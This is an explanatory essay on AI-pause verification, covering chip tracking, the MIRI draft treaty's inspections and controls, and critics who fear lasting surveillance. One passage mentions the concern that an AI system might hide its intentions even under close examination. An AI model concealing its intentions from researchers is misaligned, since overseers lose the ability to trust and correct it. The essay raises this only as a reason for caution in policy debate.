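# Would the monitoring built to verify an AI pause outlast the pause?

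## What an AI pause is and what might outlast it

An AI pause is an agreement to stop or strictly limit the development of AI systems more capable than today's. It may last for a fixed period or until the parties decide otherwise. Governments and companies that distrust one another are unlikely to stop on a promise alone, so proposals for a pause usually include a plan for monitoring. Monitors would track the specialized chips that AI needs, inspect the data centers that house them, and may also have to watch research. This monitoring might continue after the pause ends, even if the pause has a set end date.

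### What a pause would stop

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Computers pass an enormous amount of text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better, repeating this for weeks or months. The first stage is pretraining, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) calls the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a large language model. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the numbers, without changing them, to answer a question or carry out a task.

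A pause would restrict training, above all training runs that would produce systems stronger than today's. People could keep using existing models. But training and use aren't fully separate, because AI companies now use finished models to help build the next ones. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such a rule restricts what a company does with a model it already has. To check compliance, an inspector would have to know what the model was working on, which the size of a training run wouldn't show.

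Several milder measures go by similar names. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on what goes into AI development (such as less computing power or less use of AI to automate research) from rules that make companies hold finished models back for testing. Holding models back delays their release, but capabilities inside the companies keep growing as before. Anthropic took a different step in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic chose that delay and can end it alone, whereas a global pause would bind many parties, each with some reason to doubt the others.

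### Why the checking would start with chips

To train a leading model, a developer needs skilled people, methods, data and computing power (compute). People, methods and data are hard to inspect because researchers' knowledge is in their heads, a method can fit on a page, and data is easy to copy. Compute is easier to inspect because it comes from physical chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run takes thousands of them.

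The thousands follow from simple arithmetic. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that serves as a common unit of account, can do about 10^15 such operations a second, and a real training run might get 40% of that. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which California's frontier AI law, SB 53, begins to apply:

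10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip

That would take a single H100 about 8,000 years. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need roughly 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 45 megawatts with cooling and be hard to hide.

Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the leading factories depend on. A chip registry, a record of where each AI chip is and who owns it, could therefore start at a small number of factories.

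According to ChinaTalk's article, each step up in capability multiplies the compute required. Other things being equal, stronger systems would therefore need visibly bigger clusters, which would help inspectors. But a company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less capability than one might expect, so a cap on compute would have to be severe to come close to halting progress. Counting chips also would not show whether their owner is training models or running them, since the same chips can do both.

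### Why rivals would want verification

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Enforcement is any action to prevent, stop or punish a violation. A chip that reports its location serves verification, while a chip that an outsider can switch off remotely serves enforcement. Engineers might put both features into the same firmware, but the off switch would be much more useful to somebody who wanted to hold on to control after a pause.

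The demand for verification comes from how close the competitors are. By Amodei's estimate in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A developer who secretly kept training through a one-year pause could therefore come out ahead of everyone who complied. Each party might prefer a joint halt to a race, but prefer a race to stopping alone. OpenAI has described a mild version of this situation. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

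ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the worry about China is somewhat overdone. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods as these appear. When the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy, so the United States could perhaps regulate without an agreement. This seems plausible for the modest slowdowns that the analysis considers. But during a long and complete halt, a competitor who is six to fourteen months behind and keeps moving would catch up at some point, probably within a year or two, and from then on only its own commitment would hold it back. A stricter and longer pause therefore depends more on verification.

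The tools for verifying a pause are immature. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Leicht and Singer call verification essential where trust is scarce, and Singer adds that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Access has been difficult even where companies volunteered it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, in part because they have intellectual property to protect. Rival states would have more to protect than these companies do.

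### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has agreed to a pause, but discussion of one has advanced considerably in six months, much of it coming from AI companies. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause its own development if others verifiably did the same. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Singer says nearly 1,400 people signed. In September, Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

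Even so, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to assume a pause by America, or by Anthropic, alone, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favor one that included all relevant parties. A verified global pause would stop authoritarian states too, so Amodei's case against it has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence in safety.

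Amodei wants a law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to halt development temporarily. He also supports bills that would, among other things, track AI chips sold abroad more closely. Those bills are now part of the negotiations over the annual defense legislation. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

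The United States and China are discussing AI, but their talks cover less than this. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made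 with AI. The American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Neither side committed to slowing down. Around the time of the summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections.

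Other governments disagree about whether to create international oversight of AI. The United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have the G20 sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. His principles for the compact include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute told him they have no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause on advanced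 AI and a ban on superintelligence.

### Four things that could stay behind

If a pause happened anyway, ran for some years and then ended, the monitoring could survive it in four different forms: hardware, records, legal powers and institutions.

Monitoring hardware comes in two kinds. An on-chip mechanism is a monitoring or control feature inside the chip or its firmware, and an off-chip device is separate equipment that inspectors attach to chips, networks or power supplies. Staff can unplug an off-chip device in an afternoon. A feature in the silicon lasts as long as the chip, but that may be less worrying than it sounds because data centers replace their chips every few years. Observers would want to check whether the next generation of chips still had the feature.

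Records are registries, inspection logs and files on who trained what. They are easy to keep and copy, so a government that promised to delete them could hardly prove that it had. They also become outdated, because the location of a chip in 2028 is of little use in 2038. If officials keep a registry up to date, the more likely problem is function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original one. Customs officers, tax authorities and intelligence services could all use a current list of the world's AI chips.

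Legal powers would include the right to enter a data center, demand documents, or forbid a training run. They end when a legislature repeals them, or on a set date if the law has a sunset clause and no one renews them. Amodei wants Congress to grant a power to halt development, which would be another example and could exist without any international pause.

Finally, an institution would have staff, a budget and a director who can argue for keeping both. Unlike a registry or a sensor, it could also look for new work when its original work ended.

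The four need not survive together. A sensor is nearly useless if no law allows anyone to read it, though restoring the law could make it useful again. An inspectorate that has lost its right of entry can do little more than research. There may also be good reasons to keep some of the apparatus for a while. If a pause limited training but let chip factories keep running, unused computing power would pile up, and ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. Parties who feared this problem, known as compute overhang, would probably want to keep monitoring each other well after the limits ended.

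A pause keeps a choice open until more is known, because a world that has not built superintelligence can still decide to build it later. The worth of keeping that choice open is called option value. The objection is that the monitoring used to verify the pause could outlast it and itself cause lock-in, a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that later generations cannot practically undo.

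Critics of a verified pause argue that it would require surveillance so broad and powerful that it would outlast the pause and entrench whoever controlled it. Defenders who look to arms control reply that counting chips and inspecting large data centers resembles what states already accept for other dangerous technologies, and threatens freedom less than an unchecked race to superintelligence does. A third camp, mostly people who work on the verification technology, thinks the outcome depends on design, and that engineers and lawmakers can make the monitoring narrow and removable enough to end when the pause does.

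## What inspectors would have to see and control

The most complete specification of a verified pause is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will to adopt such a treaty does not yet exist. Still, the draft is detailed enough that one can ask whether each part would end with the pause.

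Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the decisions. A Coalition Technical Body, with seven divisions under a Director-General, would keep the records and coordinate the inspections.

### Limits on training

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Some companies had already passed that limit, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what size training becomes dangerous and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year. Models that already exist when the agreement starts would have a lower limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP. Many of them are free to download, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might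 keep people from improving them much.

A developer would need permission for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to give the technical body all its training code, supervised access to all its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a stop if the results looked worrying. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The arrangement is mainly a legal power to license training, though every application would also leave a record of who trained what and how.

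A limit this low makes the inspectors' work much harder. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,000 H100s by the earlier estimate, so a run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period would need only about 320. Including cooling, they would draw less than half a megawatt, and a satellite would be unlikely to spot them.

### Why 16 chips

The draft would therefore also require any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if they work on a task together, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second.

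Suppose somebody keeps exactly 16 H100s in an undeclared room, as the draft would allow, and runs them at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second:

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 FLOP ÷ (6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ (6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles an H100's speed.

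On either assumption, the 16-chip threshold protects the ban much better than it protects the licensing rule. Someone with 16 chips could pass the licensing rule's 10^22 FLOP within weeks, without reporting it or being inspected. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the ban's 10^24 FLOP would take years, by which time the chips would be old and somebody might have revealed the project. The ceiling on improving existing models looks weaker. The same chips would reach its 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in ten weeks on the faster assumptions, so a small group could download a strong model and illegally improve it without being inspected.

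Owners could also get around the limit by pooling their chips. Ten owners with 16 chips each could do 10^24 FLOP in six months if they found a way to train over slow connections. The draft forbids owners to link their chips or rotate them among sites, and it restricts research into training methods that would make pooling practical.

A lower number would close some of these gaps. With eight chips, the two times would rise to 36 days and ten years. But small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. So 16 is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what inspectors could plausibly find, and the technical body could lower it later.

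The table applies the 40% assumption to larger clusters. Its last column gives the date by which Scher and colleagues would want governments to be monitoring clusters of each size.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
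| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

A real run would not divide so neatly over 100,000 chips, but the order of magnitude explains why the draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. An inspector who visited a large data center once a month could arrive weeks after a violation had ended.

### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

On the first day, officials would go to every data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. Owners of any set of chips above the limit would have to report it. Officials would check these reports against electricity use and several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. Aluminum smelters draw power on a similar scale, so inspectors might visit all of them to check that none had been converted into data centers.

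Satellites and power data are little help in finding smaller clusters, so officials would also have to interview technicians, pay owners to come forward, run sting operations and watch the black market. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and gather everything above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years is probably more realistic, so the most intrusive part of the search, among small firms and university departments, would also last longest.

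Owners could keep their chips. Most large data centers would stay where they are and receive monitors, while clusters below 1,000 would move into monitored buildings, where their owners could use them remotely. Each state would file a register of its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

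Monitors would follow new chips through fabrication, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any factory where this was impossible would have to stop making chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. A cap would also limit the compute overhang, but it would give the Council another power over industry.

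This attention to individual chips follows an argument made a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A state that wanted to cheat could split a training run among twenty data centers with 5,000 chips each. Five thousand H100s draw only about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so there would be many places to hide each cluster. Most data centers have nothing to do with AI, and some run classified government networks, so opening all of them to foreign inspectors would be a large intrusion for little gain. The advanced chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

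Tracking chips would make inspections unnecessary at many buildings, but it would require far more records. A list of large data centers has hundreds of entries and changes slowly, whereas a list of chips has millions and somebody has to update it each time a chip changes hands, from manufacture to destruction. Scher and Thiergart describe a central registry that records the new owner and location at every transfer. The MIRI draft asks states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips that stay in sets of 16 or fewer. If owners had to keep reporting after the pause, officials would always know who had substantial computing power, down to individual university laboratories.

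### Inside the data center

The same chips can train a model or run one, and running models would remain legal, so the draft has member states accept continuous on-site verification. The options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the declarations.

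The technical body could also make training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so chips connected by slow cables could still run models for users but would be of little use for training. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Nearly all of this equipment is off-chip and removable, but for the later stages of the plan, Scher and colleagues want the technical body to develop monitoring inside the chips themselves. Their list of methods includes remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. They cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state covertly trying to defeat them. Owners would benefit considerably, with fewer inspectors in their buildings, more freedom in using their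 chips, and perhaps no need to gather them in declared sites. But the monitoring and the means of disabling the chips would then be built into the hardware. A two-year pause might end before such chips were common, while after a ten-year pause most of the world's AI chips would probably contain these mechanisms.

The draft would let a state request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site when it has credible evidence of a violation. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

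The technical body would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. This may matter more for the survival of records than any other provision in the draft, because both governments would still have copies even if the technical body destroyed its files on the last day of the pause.

Verification does not strictly require this much sharing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same chip limits but has a standing agency keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Scher and colleagues chose wider sharing because they believe the United States and China would each insist on doing their own analysis. They may well be right,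 and if so, the two countries are more likely to sign the version of the treaty that leaves more records behind.

### Checks on researchers

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the draft restricts research too. The restricted topics include methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, training across scattered small clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would sort this research into a controlled class, which they would monitor, and a banned class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted.

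To check this, inspectors would have to watch people. Every state would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, perhaps with someone from the home state present. Monitors could track the employment of anyone who had worked on a restricted topic, and auditors could work inside high-risk organizations. The text on the book's website would also have monitors track the researchers' "whereabouts". People who reported violations would get protection from retaliation and, if they needed it, asylum abroad.

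The number of people tracked would depend on whom officials decide to include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Files on researchers would stay useful longer than files on chips, because a career lasts decades. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers could enable authoritarian abuse, but they consider the current AI race the greater danger.

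### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. They would also track and license sales of other advanced chips to those states. That category starts at the 28-nanometer process, so it includes many ordinary products. The hope is that access to chips would give those states a reason to join.

Refusing chips might not be enough, so the draft would also let a member take what it calls Protective Actions if there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the facility. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate,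 and the member would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The other members would agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action, but the member would not need its approval beforehand.

The draft sets a low bar for suspicion because it presumes that unauthorized development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. A secret training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could therefore count as evidence of that aim, although 50 to 100 models had already passed that size by mid-2025.

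### How the agreement would end

The agreement would have no end date, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. All members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but only the Executive Council could amend the text, and only by consensus. One founding power could therefore keep the restrictions in force even if everyone else objected. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it.

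A state could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it would have to disable all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making machines or hand them over to a Council-approved custodian. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. In effect, it could end the inspections only by giving up the equipment being inspected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also mention harsher options they left out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

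None of the draft's fifteen articles contains a trigger for ending the agreement as a whole or a rule on what would then happen to the chips, the registers, the files or the inspectors. Smaller parts do have end points, which are listed in the table's last column.

| What could persist | What the draft would create | Terms for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cameras, sensors and restricted network links; later, on-chip mechanisms with remote deactivation | No date for removal; a chip leaves the system when officials certify its destruction |
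| Records | Chip registers, sales histories, transfer and destruction papers, training code and reports, researchers' interviews and employment data | Confidentiality rules, but no duty to delete |
| Legal powers | Licensing of training, limits on where chips may be, compulsory reporting, production caps, research bans, challenge inspections, Protective Actions | Emergency changes to the limits lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them; factory monitoring ends if the plant closes or changes its use under supervision; each Protective Action stops when the threat does |
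| Institutions | The Executive Council, the technical body, national agencies for research control, separate American and Chinese verification programs | The Director-General can serve two four-year terms; the bodies have no end date |

The parties could negotiate the missing rules later, but by then both governments would have had the records for years without promising to give them up.

Scher and colleagues discuss when states might lift the restrictions in their explanation of the plan, but leave the conditions out of the treaty text. They suggest waiting until alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has been solving problems for years and there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Governments might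 add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting all these conditions could take decades.

The monitoring would begin before the halt. In the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China start tracking chips and research at home while they are still building confidence in each other and before any limits on training take effect. National laws would presumably authorize this early tracking, and ending a treaty would not repeal them.

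Monitoring would still be needed after the halt was lifted, because two of the suggested conditions depend on it. If the world allowed a single supervised project to build superintelligence, somebody would have to make sure that nobody else was building it, which would require a current register of chips, monitors at the factories and a right to inspect suspicious sites. Governments might by then have relaxed the research bans and raised the limits on ordinary training. But a treaty that promised to delete the chip register on the day the halt ended would be incompatible with the exit Scher and colleagues have in mind.

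## The case that a verified pause brings lasting global surveillance

The MIRI draft has no end date, and some of its monitoring would have to continue after the halt. Critics expect something similar from any serious pause, even one that governments sincerely intend to be short. Matthew Barnett makes their case most fully in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which he wrote for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

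Barnett argues that governments would tend to extend a temporary pause, and that the rewards for breaking a long one would be so large that only something close to a world government could maintain it. As training became cheaper, that government would have to watch more people more closely, creating distrust that would outlast the pause.

### Why a short pause might not end

Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others became lasting bans. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but soon resumed them. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, however, became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Barnett cites Germany as an example of a temporary measure becoming permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government announced a three-month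 nuclear moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

Barnett thinks an AI pause would follow Germany's path by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many pause advocates worry most about a system that hides its intentions even when researchers examine it closely. If governments demanded strict proof of safety before lifting the pause, Barnett doubts developers could supply it within decades.

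The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), similarly objects that the word "pause" suggests a solution is near and that the rules could be much looser once it is found. Hanson sees little reason to expect dramatic gains in controlling AI, so the rules could last as long as regulators kept expressing concern. A pause might also delay the solution, because people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. One reader replied under his post that haste makes AI companies careless, and that more time would let them apply the safety methods they already have. That seems a good reason for a pause of some months, but governments couldn't use it to decide when to end a longer one.

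The length of a pause would depend heavily on how much proof of safety governments required before ending it. They license aircraft and medicines based on tests rather than strict proof, and the MIRI researchers ask for a consensus that alignment methods would work. Even a consensus could take decades, so a lower standard weakens Barnett's argument but does not refute it.

A compute overhang could also make lifting the pause more frightening the longer it lasted. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimates that better hardware alone would make AI systems run at least 16 times faster after ten years, and 256 times faster after twenty. Barnett suspects that governments would foresee a sudden jump in capability and keep extending the pause, or lift it very slowly. Other groups might defend the pause for other reasons, such as fear of losing jobs to AI.

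Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without such rules. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. The restrictions must have no fixed, predictable end date, but they need not last forever or start as a pause. Ordinary rules could become so strict that they amount to a ban, as he thinks has happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990. His range therefore covers much more than extended pauses, and it isn't an estimate of the chance of global surveillance.

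### Why a long pause might need a police state

Barnett suggests that a country that left the pause and built advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares the temptation to leave with the temptation to become a tax haven. Most governments would benefit from a common minimum tax on capital, but they have failed to stop some countries from undercutting it, and the reward for defecting on AI would be far larger. He concludes that maintaining a pause for long would probably take a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

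Hanson also thinks AI rules would in effect require a world government, whereas existing global regulators can do little more than scold and nudge. He adds that regulatory agencies often widen their scope even when public opinion and technology stay the same. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, an agency that started with a few frontier companies might end up overseeing most computing. Regulators could try to avoid this by controlling only the most powerful systems of the day and relaxing the rules for older capabilities. But if their limits held the leaders back, more and more developers would catch up and need regulating too.

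Cheaper training would also increase the number of people inspectors had to watch. Tracking hardware would not be enough, because much of AI progress comes from better methods, which researchers can develop on a small scale and share online. Barnett thinks that halting this progress would take a global police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech. The MIRI draft partly supports his view, since it would ban publishing or teaching certain research. But it relies on national agencies and inspectors to enforce the ban and does not propose a world police force.

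Barnett expects the damage to outlast the pause. After a long time under such a regime, people might remain distrustful and institutions corrupt, much as communist rule had a lasting effect on politics in eastern Germany.

Belrose opposes a pause for two reasons. She thinks governments are unlikely to establish a global pause that works. She also thinks that if they did, the system for enforcing it would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. She considers such a tyranny an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. She refers readers to Barnett for the details, and the rest of her essay discusses the likely consequences of a pause that is not international.

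The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group at Georgia Tech, made a similar two-part objection in June 2026, after Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI. IGP (2026) argued that rival governments would not trust one another enough to stop or to willingly let foreigners inspect their advanced hardware and software, and that the governments that complied could not force a large state to join them. It also argued that if a pause did work, it "would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

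IGP is also concerned about which officials would hold the power. Two days before Anthropic's statement, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government confidential access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. IGP worries that national security claims tend to strengthen the state at the expense of individual freedom, as with encryption, which the US government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep out of civilian hands. This matters for a pause because security agencies would probably do part of the verification, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether secret monitoring had ended.

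Barnett and Hanson both accept that a severe enough danger could justify drastic measures. Barnett would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he wants strong evidence first, and in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on ordinary human morality. That assessment is probably the most dated part of his essay, since AI companies have since paused some of their own work over safety concerns. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could accept his whole argument about surveillance and still want the pause.

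### Where the image of total surveillance comes from

To show what enforcement might look like, Barnett quotes a scene by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the scene, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send encrypted video and sound. AI software looks for suspicious activity and alerts "freedom officers", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calculates that if a tag cost about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP.

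Bostrom was not describing an AI pause. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would refrain, but the few who did not could destroy one city after another. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes this condition by three features:

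- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Preventing it across the full range of possible technologies would take both extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to restrain states.

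Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not judge these remedies overall. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never let anyone try an alternative. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, because an emergency might leave no time to build it. He quotes a warning that such a system, once established, would be "difficult to dismantle", which is essentially the critics' worry about a verified pause.

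In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion of an early version of the paper, a commenter thought the freedom tag was clearly an extreme hypothetical but predicted that people would report it as a policy recommendation.

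Whether the tag is relevant to AI depends on what a dangerous project needs. Authorities would have to watch everybody if the ingredients for a catastrophe were in every home, but if the ingredients are scarce, they can control those instead. A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom says only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and efforts to stop their spread. A training run on thousands of specialized chips is more like the real bomb than the imaginary one. That would change if a laptop could one day train a dangerous system, but this possibility has little bearing on a pause of two or three years.

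### Whether any pause would lead there

Barnett's argument gives more support to the claim that a very long pause would need a police state than to the claim that any pause would lead to one. He says a police state is plausibly the only way to sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades, though he admits that even this is uncertain. He is "quite uncertain" about a brief pause. In the comments under his essay, he said he had argued that a brief pause could become indefinite but had taken no strong position on that question.

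Getting from a brief pause to a lasting police state takes three steps, whose probabilities multiply:

P(lasting police state, given a pause) = P(the pause becomes very long) × P(states build a police state to maintain it, given that it does) × P(the police state survives the pause, given that they build it)

Someone could find each step fairly plausible and still think the final outcome unlikely. If, for illustration, each of the three steps had an even chance, the probability of the outcome would be one in eight, which would still be an alarming risk.

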